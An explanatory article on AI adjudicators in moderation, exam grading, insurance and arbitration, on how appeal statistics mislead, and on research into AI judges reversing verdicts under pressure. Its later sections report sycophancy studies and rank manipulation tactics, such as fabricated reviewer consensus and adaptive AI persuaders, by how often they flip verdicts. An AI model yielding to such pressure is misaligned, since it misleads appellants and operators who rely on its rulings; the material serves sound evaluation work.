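# AI adjudicators and appeals: accepting sound evidence while resisting pressure

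## What an appeal to an AI adjudicator has to do

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that applies written rules to a person's case and issues or recommends a decision. The rules may be a platform's community standards, a marking scheme, an insurance policy or a contract. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, though some systems still use older kinds of machine learning. People who dislike the result can often appeal, which means asking for a different decision and giving a reason.

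A sound appeal supplies verified evidence, or a correct argument, showing that the rules require a different outcome. Evidence counts as verified once someone other than the appellant has checked it. Pressure is anything in an appeal that influences a decision without bearing on what the rules require, such as repetition, anger, flattery, threats, claimed authority or polished style. An appeal process has to do two things that are each easy alone: let sound appeals change the first decision (the decision under appeal) and stop pressure from changing it.

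### Where AI decides and where it advises

Content moderation is the field where AI most often decides alone. TikTok removed about 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, and automated systems found and took down 178 million of them, according to company figures reported by IT-Online. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, language models have replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times figure cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The article adds that Meta plans to reach 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta defends the change by saying that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than people in its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Users can still appeal, and people still make certain high-impact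 decisions, including the final decision on appeals against a disabled account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

In grading, Texas has gone furthest towards letting the machine decide. Since December 2023 the state's education agency has used an automated engine to score written answers in its school tests, the STAAR exams. According to the Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, the agency trained the engine on 3,000 essays that people had scored, and the engine now grades every English-language answer first. People double-check about a quarter of the answers, as well as any the engine flags for falling between two scores or containing unfamiliar language. For most essays, then, the engine's score stands unless a school asks for a rescore. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that schools made 64,489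 such requests on reading exams in spring 2026 and that humans did all the rescoring. State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT. This matters for appeals because nobody can argue with a scoring engine, whereas a language model takes in arguments as readily as essays. England does not allow the Texan arrangement. Its exams regulator, Ofqual (2026), holds that using AI as the sole means of setting a student's mark breaks its regulations.

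Insurers use AI both to decide claims and to advise the people who decide them. For German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims with no human involvement in 2025. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software extracts the text of an uploaded invoice, AI models compare details such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and staff receive the cases where the system is uncertain. For Australian claims over food spoiled in power cuts and storms, Allianz uses AI only to advise. Seven AI agents (models that each carry out one task, such as checking cover or looking for fraud) prepare the claim, and a person makes the final payout decision, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Any claim that the agents would reject goes to an experienced handler.

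Dispute resolution is more cautious still. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles only two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. It summarises the submissions, lets the parties correct the summaries, analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then revises the draft, decides the case and issues the award. The system had not produced an award by March 2026, and *The AI Arbitrator* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) attributes the delay partly to the need for both sides' consent. The parties see the final award but never the AI's analysis or draft, so they can correct a misstated fact in a summary but can't help the human arbitrator catch a mistake in the AI's reasoning.

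### How a language model judge reaches a verdict

A language model judge works on one long text. The text starts with the operator's instructions, which give the rules, the task and the required form of the answer. The case file comes next, followed by the turns of the conversation. The model then generates its answer a fragment of a word at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. Software or a second model extracts the verdict from the answer. If the person appeals in the same conversation, the appeal is added after the first verdict, and the model generates a new answer from the whole text.

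This procedure does not separate evidence from assertion. Markers in the text show the model which party wrote a passage, but not whether anyone has checked it. The sentence "the shop has confirmed my purchase" reads the same whether or not it is true. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the person they are talking to even when that person is wrong. In experiments, an AI judge often changes its verdict when someone simply pushes back.

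### Two failures and two rates

An appeal process can fail by refusing a sound appeal or by yielding to pressure, and lawyers know both faults from human judges. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, write that a judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so". They derive the need to be persuadable from the old principle that a decision-maker must hear the other side. A judge who has decided before listening gives no real hearing and is also less likely to be right. Persuadability must have a limit because judges are appointed to give the parties their own judgment, and someone who always agrees with the latest or most skilful speaker isn't doing that.

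Each failure has a rate that measures it. A reversal is a change of the first decision after an appeal, so:

- **Sound-appeal reversal rate** = sound appeals that change the decision ÷ all sound appeals. It should be near 100%.
- **Pressure reversal rate** = appeals containing only pressure that change the decision ÷ all appeals containing only pressure. It should be near 0%.

Neither rate means much without the other, as a few imaginary judges show.

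| Judge | Sound-appeal reversal rate | Pressure reversal rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always changes its mind | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| Strict | 55% | 5% | 50 |
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 90 |

A developer who tested only for resistance to pressure would give a perfect score to a judge that never changes its mind, because its pressure reversal rate is 0%, and one who tested only for openness to evidence would do the same for a judge that always gives in, because its sound-appeal reversal rate is 100%. The developer can detect both failures by subtracting the pressure reversal rate from the sound-appeal reversal rate. The difference is zero for any judge that ignores what an appeal contains, and 100 points for one that reverses on every sound appeal and never under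 pressure. Medical statisticians use the same subtraction, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

The difference cannot replace the two rates, though. The lenient judge and the strict judge both score 50, but the lenient one gives in to 40 of every 100 appeals that contain only pressure, while the strict one rejects 45 of every 100 people who have shown they are right. Which is worse depends on the stakes. Wrongly restoring a violent video does a different kind of harm from wrongly failing a student, and the operator has to choose openly which kind of error to risk more.

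Plain accuracy, the share of all appeals that a judge decides correctly, is a poor measure of how well it handles appeals. Suppose 1,000 appeals arrive, of which 50 are sound and the rest are only pressure. A judge that never changes its mind decides 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but rejects all 50 sound appeals. A careful judge that grants about 47 of the sound appeals and wrongly grants 5% of the other 950, also about 47, has the same accuracy, and roughly half of its reversals are mistakes. When sound appeals are rare, even a low rate of reversing under pressure can make a large share of reversals wrong.

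Both rates also require knowing in advance which appeals are sound, and an ordinary count of reversals does not provide that. Dallas school officials pointed to the many test scores that had risen after human rescoring, but a Texas judge was not persuaded. According to the opinion quoted in the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, the rescoring showed whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" Researchers at Meta used mostly cases with known answers in *Jagged Judges* (2026), so they could count a changed verdict as corrective if it moved towards the known answer and as corrupting if it moved away. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose appeals on which real judges had split. Those appeals have no agreed answer, so they measured how far the verdict followed the skill of the advocate. The two reversal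 rates suit cases that the rules settle, which probably include most disputes over missing receipts but few constitutional questions.

### Five appeals over one laptop

Consider an invented insurance claim. A pipe bursts in a flat and ruins a laptop. The tenant's home insurance covers water damage to electronics if the policyholder supplies proof of purchase. The policy's definitions accept a receipt, a shop's sales record or a manufacturer's registration in the policyholder's name. The insurer's AI adjudicator accepts the photographs and the plumber's invoice, finds no proof of purchase in the file and refuses the claim. On that file the refusal is correct. The policyholder might appeal in any of these ways:

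1. The policyholder sends an order number, and the shop confirms to the insurer that it sold this laptop to this person. The appeal should succeed. The only thing missing from the claim was proof of purchase, and now the insurer has it from someone other than the policyholder.
2. The policyholder writes that a receipt exists and attaches nothing. This should not change the decision yet. Anyone can write that sentence, and an insurer that paid on the strength of it would have no proof-of-purchase condition left. But the statement may be true, and the adjudicator should ask for the receipt.
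3. The policyholder argues that the policy accepts other proof. Suppose that in this version the file already held the manufacturer's registration, which a clerk had checked, and the adjudicator refused the claim because it looked only for a receipt. The appeal should succeed, although it adds no new fact, because the adjudicator misapplied the rule. Without a registration in the file, the same argument would be right about the policy and would change nothing.
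4. The policyholder sends an angry letter that calls the refusal a disgrace and threatens bad reviews. It should fail. Nothing in it bears on whether the policyholder bought the laptop.
5. The policyholder asks for a second look, with no reasons, and sends the same request five times. It should fail all five times, since the fifth copy contains only what the first did.

The shop's record and the argument about the policy are both sound, but an adjudicator has to check them in different ways, because the record fills a gap in the facts and the argument corrects a misread rule. The bare statement about a receipt is neither sound nor pressure, since nobody has verified it but a receipt would matter under the rules. A test should leave such appeals out of both rates, count them separately, and score the adjudicator on whether it asks for the evidence.

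A fair test must also take its pressure-only appeals from cases where the first decision was right. If the angry letter arrived in the version of the case where the registration was already in the file, reversing the decision would be correct regardless of the anger.

### Sympathy, anger and good prose

An appeal can be sympathetic without being sound. If the policyholder is a student who had a nearly finished thesis on the laptop and can't afford another, a decent person would want to help. But those facts, even if true, don't show who bought the laptop. They would become relevant if the policy had a hardship clause, and the insurer would then have to check them, so whether an appeal is sound or merely pressure depends on the rules. Many content moderation rules make context relevant. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that people appealing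 a removal should have the chance to explain context that a human or AI moderator may have missed, for example that a post was satire or condemned what it showed. Where the rules exempt satire, explaining that a post was satirical can be a correct argument for restoring it. An insurer that thinks its rules are too harsh can add a hardship clause for everyone, which is fairer than having an adjudicator make exceptions for the claimants who tell their story best.

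An angry appellant can still be right. Suppose a furious letter includes, between two insults, an order number that the shop later confirms. The adjudicator should pay the claim because of the order number. Pressure is a feature of parts of an appeal rather than of the person who wrote it, so an adjudicator that learned to distrust angry appellants would still be letting something irrelevant influence its decisions. One way to check for this is to remove the insults and threats, leave the evidence and arguments unchanged, and see whether the decision stays the same.

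The same check works for polish, whose influence is harder to notice because good writing often accompanies good reasoning. When a team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) had three leading AI systems grade more than 750 psychology essays, the systems were "oversensitive to linguistic features" in a way human examiners were not. A marking scheme may give an essay some credit for style, but style should not affect a decision about a wet laptop, where a clumsy note with a confirmed order number should beat an eloquent page without one.

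## What appeal statistics show about first decisions

Published appeal statistics usually give the share of appeals that succeed, and that share differs widely between fields. In 2024, American insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of appealed refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled people. This figure comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. In England, exam boards changed 24% of the grades that schools challenged in summer 2025, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

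The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets social media users appeal a platform's decision to the platform itself. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed to them since the Act began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it was able to review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

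| First decisions | Appeals | Share that succeeded | Who decided first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 million treatment refusals, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7% | People and AI, in unknown proportions |
| 6.5 million exam grades, England, summer 2025 | 4.6% of grades | 24% | People |
| Platform moderation decisions, EU, from the start of the Act to early 2026 | 165 million | 30% | People and AI, in unknown proportions |
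| Platform decisions disputed before the Dublin body, April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 decided | 59% of those reviewed; 88% counting wins by default | People and AI, in unknown proportions |

The exam figures are the only ones for which we know whether people or AI made the first decisions. About 73,000 examiner contracts covered the marking in summer 2025, according to Ofqual. American insurers use AI to review some requests, but the statistics they send to the government don't separate out the refusals that involved AI. Platforms rely heavily on automation. TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of the rule-breaking content covered by one of its EU reports before any person had looked at it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The Commission's 30% figure combines automated and human decisions, so nobody can use it to compare AI with human moderators.

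### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The table covers only decisions that people chose to appeal, and people who have been wronged are more likely to appeal. Its figures therefore don't show that insurers get four in five of all refusals wrong, or that exam boards get one in four of all grades wrong.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 5% of the rightly refused. The reviewers grant 90% of the sound appeals and 20% of the unsound ones.

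| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Claimants who appeal | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Appeals that succeed | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| Refusals left standing | 55 | 891 | 946 |

The reversal rate is 54 out of 95, or 57%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. A journalist who reported that the insurer was wrong more than half the time would overstate its error rate almost sixfold. The insurer could not claim that appeals had corrected its mistakes either, because 55 of the 100 wrong refusals still stand. In 50 of those cases the claimant never appealed, and in 5 the claimant appealed and lost. The reviewers also paid 9 claims that the policy did not cover.

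In general, if *W* wrongly refused and *R* rightly refused people appeal, and reviewers grant a share *s* of the sound appeals and a share *u* of the unsound ones, then

reversal rate = (*W* × *s* + *R* × *u*) ÷ (*W* + *R*).

The formula includes neither the number of refusals nor the number of errors. A second insurer might also refuse 1,000 claims but get 300 of them wrong. If its customers find appealing harder, so that again only 50 of the wrongly refused and 45 of the rightly refused appeal, it will leave 255 wrong refusals standing but publish the same statistics as the first insurer: 1,000 refusals, 95 appeals and 54 reversals.

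Appeal statistics put limits on the error rate, but the limits can be far apart. Medicare Advantage members and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024, and insurers reversed about 380,000. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9% of all refusals were wrong. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. If all of those were wrong too, and the insurers were right in every appeal they rejected, the error rate would be 98%, which is implausible but consistent with the appeal figures.

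Appeal statistics can also make first decisions look more accurate than they are. Exam boards in England changed only 1.1% of all grades in 2025. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, warns that this figure "might beguile the unwary" into thinking that the other 98.9% were right. That would be true only if there were no mistakes among the 95.4% of grades that nobody challenged.

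### Who appeals, and how much it matters

English exam boards accept review requests only from schools and colleges, so somebody who knows the marking scheme has usually judged the challenge worth making. Schools aim these challenges where a small change would matter most. A quarter of the challenged grades at GCSE, the exams pupils take at about 16, were a grade 3. Ofqual suggests the likely reason is that many courses and jobs require a grade 4, the next grade up.

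The direction of the changes fits that account. Reviews that changed the mark on a GCSE paper lowered it about 30% of the time. Yet of the 243,150 GCSE grades that schools challenged, boards raised 58,500 and lowered 230. A pupil one mark short of a grade 4 will pass if a review adds a mark, but will still have a grade 3 if it removes one. If schools mostly pick pupils like that, nearly all grade changes will be increases, even if reviews are as likely to lower marks as to raise them.

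The success rate of challenges also varies by subject. Schools challenged 9.3% of GCSE engineering grades and 8.9% of economics grades, but exam boards changed about 9% of the challenged grades in engineering and about 38% in economics. Schools may be better at choosing which grades to challenge in some subjects, or the marking may differ. The figures can't show which explanation is right.

Sherwood considers the marks on individual papers more revealing than the grades. Reviews changed 38.8% of the marks they covered across GCSEs and A levels (taken at about 18), and Sherwood asks how many errors there must be in the 97.1% of marks that nobody reviewed. It is a good question, but we can't answer it by applying the 38.8% to all 17.5 million marks. That would give nearly seven million errors, but only if schools chose papers for review at random, which they plainly don't. Many of the changes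 were also tiny. Among the reviewed GCSE marks, 16% moved by a single mark, which usually doesn't change the grade.

At Appeals Centre Europe, success rates vary by appellant even within one kind of case. Three civil society groups sent it posts that they had reported as hate speech and that platforms had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 84% of the reviewed disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group, but in 67% of those from Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium and 64% of those from the Polish "NEVER AGAIN" Association. Some of this difference may reflect weaker moderation in Slovak or how carefully each group picks its cases. The three groups supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes about content left online, so the 63% success rate for that category largely reflects cases brought by three experienced organisations.

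The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and the success rate stayed above 80% every year. If only the people with the strongest cases had been appealing in 2019, the success rate should have dropped as people with weaker cases began to appeal. The consistently high rate suggests that many people who had not been appealing had good cases, though changes in membership or in what insurers refuse could also have kept it up.

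Making appeals easier also changes which decisions get appealed. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made promises by Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The reporting tool must take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The reversal rate on Facebook and Instagram may well change in 2027 even if Meta moderates no better or worse than before.

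The reversal rate could even fall while appeals correct more mistakes. If a simpler form led 90 of the 100 wrongly refused claimants in the example of 1,000 refusals to appeal, along with 450 of the 900 rightly refused, the same reviewers would grant 171 of the 540 appeals. The reversal rate would drop from 57% to 32%, while the number of wrong refusals left standing would drop from 55 to 19. But reviewers would also wrongly pay 90 claims instead of 9, because they would still grant a fifth of the unsound appeals. An insurer that makes appealing easier therefore needs reviewers who are much less likely to grant unsound appeals.

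### What changes between the first decision and the appeal

A correct reversal does not necessarily mean that the first decision was a mistake. In the laptop claim, the insurer was right to refuse payment when it had no proof of purchase, and to pay once the shop confirmed the sale. An adjudicator that decided every case correctly on the evidence it had could still have a reversal rate of 100% if everyone who appealed sent in the missing document.

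KFF suggests that the high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals might mean that insurers should have approved the requests at the start, or that the first requests lacked the paperwork to justify the treatment. The patient faces the same delay either way, but the distinction matters a lot for improving the adjudicator. The first problem calls for better decisions, and the second for a better form or a system that requests missing paperwork before it refuses.

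The gap between insurers is hard to interpret for the same reason. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene also refused a large share of requests, 12.3%. It may refuse too readily, it may refuse incomplete requests and approve them once they are complete, or its appeal reviewers may approve almost everything. Kaiser is also an unusual comparison, because it generally runs its own hospitals and people appealed only 1.6% of its refusals.

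Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, shows how much the type of case matters. It requires advance approval for only a few services, some of which are often cosmetic. In 2022 it refused 27.6% of requests, a far larger share than the private insurers did, yet only 28.7% of appeals succeeded. The success rate ranged from 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services to 63.9% for medical equipment such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, so the overall rate mostly reflects which services people appealed about.

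Reversal rates also depend on the reviewers. If those in the 1,000-refusals example granted 60% of the unsound appeals instead of 20%, 72 of 95 appeals would succeed and the reversal rate would rise from 57% to 76%, even though the first decisions had not changed. An insurer might prefer generous reviewers because paying a small claim costs less than disputing it. Outside reviewers may also interpret the rules differently. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision fits the platform's own policies, including their exceptions, and refers to human rights when it does. A moderator with a few seconds for each post, or an AI system trained on such moderators' decisions, may have applied a cruder version of the same rule.

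Some first decisions are reversed without anyone reviewing the case. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times in the year to March 2026. In the cases it reviewed, it reversed the platform's decision 1,714 times and confirmed it 1,193 times. Users won 88% of disputes if the defaults are counted and 59% if they are not.

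The body's first report shows how easily the two get mixed up. It had ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* calls that figure striking but notes that it includes cases where the platform sent nothing. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that about two-thirds of the rulings against platforms were defaults. The Commission reports a much lower rate for all such bodies in the first half of 2025, when they overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they closed.

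Suspended accounts are the extreme case. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100, so almost every user who got a decision won by default. When any platform did supply the content behind a suspension, users won about 35% of the time. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the other suspensions, because platforms determine which cases come with evidence and may find it easier to supply the content when the user did break the rules.

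A win before the Centre may also change nothing. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, and it issued more than 1,000 in the three civil society groups' disputes but knows of only a handful that the platforms acted on. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude, but TikTok left up a news video about the war in Ukraine, with an AI-generated voice dubbed over the presenter, after the Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules. If a reversal counts only when the outcome changes, the rate is well below 59%, but the exact figure is unknown.

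Users choose which cases to bring to Meta's Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation. The Board then chooses which of those appeals to hear, looking for difficult or important ones. A reversal rate calculated from these few cases would therefore be a poor measure of how well Meta moderates ordinary posts.

### What companies report about their own AI

A company can avoid the problem of self-selected appellants by testing its moderators directly, and Meta says it has done so. In a November 2026 statement to the Guardian, the company repeated its claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against violating content, and said they also find 10% more actual violations.

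*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises the very different account that employees gave the Guardian. They said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that they should leave up. They also described "skeleton teams" with two-thirds or even half of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can fix a complicated case.

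Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose 90% of the posts in a test are in English and 10% are in other languages. Human reviewers get 10% wrong in both groups, while the AI gets 8% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages. The AI's overall error rate is then 8.7%, which is 13% below the human rate, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than humans on posts in other languages. These numbers are invented, but an average like Meta's is compatible with a gap like this.

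The 13% is also a relative figure. If human reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the AI gets 8.7 wrong, and if they get 2 wrong, it gets 1.74 wrong. The total number of mistakes matters to users too. An AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision will make more mistakes overall once it makes about 15% more decisions than the people it replaced, which is quite likely because automated review is cheap. Finding more real violations is a benefit, but it does not help people whose harmless posts are removed.

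The employees' evidence also has a selection problem, because staff who handle complaints see the posts that went wrong and hear little about the millions that the AI handled properly. Some have also seen the same technology replace their colleagues, which may affect their view of it. Their account is good evidence that certain kinds of mistake occur and have become harder to correct, but it doesn't show how common those mistakes are or whether human reviewers made fewer of them. Still, if corrections have become harder to get, a falling reversal rate at Meta wouldn't prove that moderation had improved.

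TikTok's EU report gave an even more flattering figure, with 97.6% of automated decisions later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads. The value of that figure depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If people checked a random sample, it is a real estimate of accuracy. If TikTok counted a removal as accurate whenever nobody successfully appealed it, the figure would include every mistaken removal that the user didn't appeal. Even if the figure is right, the report covered about 112 million removals, most of them automated, so a 2.4% error rate would mean roughly 2.5 million mistakes.

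### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is the error rate among all first decisions, including those that nobody appealed, and it would be fairly cheap to collect. An operator could draw a random sample of these decisions and have experts decide each case again without seeing the first result. A sample with 400 refusals would measure an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. The experts would need the file as it stood on the day of the first decision, or they would count missing documents as mistakes in the decision. Several experts should judge each case, because a single second opinion shows only that two decision-makers disagree. The Texas judge made this objection to the Dallas rescoring figures.

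Exam boards already run similar checks, which catch errors whether or not a school complains. Examiners who mark on paper send samples of their work to a more senior examiner, and a board can stop someone whose marking falls short and give the scripts to another person, according to the official guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works*. Such checks can also produce much larger estimates of error than appeals do. Research reported in The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* suggested that many thousands more pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded the grades. By comparison, reviews in summer 2025 changed fewer than 59,000 GCSE grades across all subjects.

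Other records would separate the remaining causes:

| Possible reason for a high reversal rate | What to record or test |
|---|---|
| Many first decisions are wrong | Expert decisions on a random sample of all cases |
| Mainly people with strong cases appeal | Error rates in that sample for people who appealed and people who did not |
| Appellants send new documents | Whether the reviewer relied on anything missing from the original file |
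| Reviewers are generous | How often reviewers grant test appeals that experts know to be unsound |
| The other side never replied | A separate count of default decisions |

Test appeals also measure the reviewer's two reversal rates directly, but only if the reviewer cannot tell them from real ones.

To evaluate AI decisions specifically, operators would have to record whether a person or a model made each first decision, and which version of the model. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because people often get the harder cases. In Texas, people check the essays that the scoring engine flags as unusual, and many insurers and platforms pass their hardest cases to staff. People may therefore make more mistakes than the model even if they are better judges. A fair comparison would give both the same cases or assign cases at random.

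Some of this may soon be available for American health insurance. According to KFF, the agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed data collection on refusals and appeals in 2026, broken down by plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Since January 2026, the agency has also been testing AI and other technology for reviewing requests in traditional Medicare in six states. Appeals about the same services in other states could serve as a comparison if the agency publishes how many patients appealed, what they submitted and why each decision was reversed.

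## How far AI judges give way when challenged

Experimenters can challenge a model's answer when they already know whether it is right, which appeal statistics cannot do. The first experiments of this kind tested chatbots rather than judges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. They attributed this partly to preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly, because people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched the user's views. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with known answers and followed each answer with a sceptical remark. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17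 percentage points on average. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, separated changes towards the right answer from changes away from it. Three chatbots gave way in 58.2% of cases, moving to the right answer in 43.5% and to a wrong one in 14.7%. *SycEval* calls both kinds of change sycophancy, but an appeal process needs changes towards the right answer, as long as a good reason prompted them.

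### Nine judges under six kinds of pressure

For *Jagged Judges*, researchers at Meta tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges on six datasets. Three datasets concern safety, for example whether a chatbot's reply to a manipulative request was harmful. The others cover whether a text is toxic, whether a machine wrote it, and whether a reply to a political question hedges or refuses to answer. The judges answered each question once by choosing between two labels and once by giving a score from 1 to 5. With hedging and refusal counted as separate questions, there were seven questions and so 14 judging tasks, each with about 100 items.

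The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without any pressure. Then they measured how often verdicts changed when nothing relevant had changed, by repeating the question, adding random characters to the instructions and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

The AI judges then faced up to ten challenges per conversation. Every challenge opposed the first verdict, whether or not that verdict was right. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed after one challenge and after ten. A score counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

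| Type of pressure | Two labels, 1 challenge | Two labels, 10 challenges | Score 1–5, 1 challenge | Score 1–5, 10 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| A made-up consensus of reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| A rotation of these four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
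| An AI persuader that adapts to the judge | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Doubt, counterarguments and claimed expertise changed few verdicts after the second challenge. The made-up consensus had the strongest initial effect, which levelled off after about four challenges, and repeating it worked better than mixing it with the weaker tactics. The AI persuader, which tailored each challenge to the conversation so far, was still changing verdicts at the tenth challenge.

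The headline figures in *Jagged Judges* are higher than most of those in the table: verdicts changed 25–71% of the time under scripted pushback and 62–91% of the time under the AI persuader. Three models took turns as the persuader, and the researchers counted a verdict as changed if any of the three changed it. The second range therefore describes an appellant who can try three AI advocates and use whichever one wins. Against a single persuader, about half of the verdicts had changed after ten challenges.

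Judges were least steady when deciding whether a machine had written a text. They have to infer this from style, with nothing to check it against, and 91% of their scores on this task changed under at least one persuader. A judge this easily swayed might help a student accused of having a chatbot write an essay, but it would also acquit students who did cheat.

The direction in which pressure moved judges also depended on the form of the answer. When judges chose between two labels, pressure moved them more often towards the stricter one, such as "unsafe", but when they gave scores, they tended to become more lenient. The researchers suspect this is because a score can change by one point at a time, while a label has to change completely. An operator who switches from labels to scores may therefore change which side benefits from pressure, even if the rules stay the same.

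Appellants may well write their appeals with the same model that judges them, and the effect depends on the model. When Claude 4.6 Opus played the persuader, it changed its own verdicts 70% of the time and those of other companies' models 47% of the time. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was less successful against itself, changing its own verdicts 19% of the time and those of other companies' models 36% of the time.

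### Which verdicts are fragile

A judge that gives the same verdict each time may still be easy to persuade. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine judges when cases were repeated, changing 2% of its verdicts, yet it was the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure, at 44%. A developer who checks reliability only by running each case twice will miss this.

Agreement between judges was a better predictor of whether a verdict would change. The more of the nine models had agreed on a case before any pressure, the less often a judge changed its verdict afterwards. This correlation had an average strength of 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency when a case was repeated and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments were reordered. The relationship with agreement ran in the same direction in all 84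 combinations of task and pressure.

Before anyone appeals, an operator could put each first decision to several models and mark the cases on which they disagree as fragile. This would miss some fragile cases, since nine models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake. Some of the fragility also comes from the cases rather than the judges. In one safety dataset, verdicts changed under the made-up consensus 37% of the time on items that had divided human annotators, compared with 27% on items where the annotators had been unanimous. Changing a verdict on a case that also divides people is a less serious fault than changing one on a clear case.

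The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, which raises the rates. When they repeated one safety task with 100 randomly chosen items, scripted pressure changed 12–20% of verdicts instead of 18–29%. The AI persuader succeeded 70% of the time on both samples. So easy cases give some protection against simple pressure but, at least on this task, none against a persistent and adaptable opponent.

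The study also didn't test human moderators on the same ten challenges, so it can't show that a person would have done better.

Different reasoning settings also complicate the comparison between models. Three of the nine, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models, reasoned before answering. They were the steadiest, keeping 79–81% of their verdicts on average across the six kinds of pressure. The other six, including every OpenAI and Anthropic model, ran without reasoning and kept 42–70%. Grok-4.1 was tested both ways and kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but the ranking may reflect the reasoning setting as much as differences between companies. Anyone choosing an adjudicator should test it with the settings it will actually use.

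### Why most changes made verdicts worse

Five of the six datasets have known answers. On these, 56–63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were away from the right answer, as were 70% of those under the AI persuader. A judge that is usually right starts with more right verdicts than wrong ones, so even random changes would do more harm than good. These percentages therefore don't show that pressure works better on right verdicts than on wrong ones.

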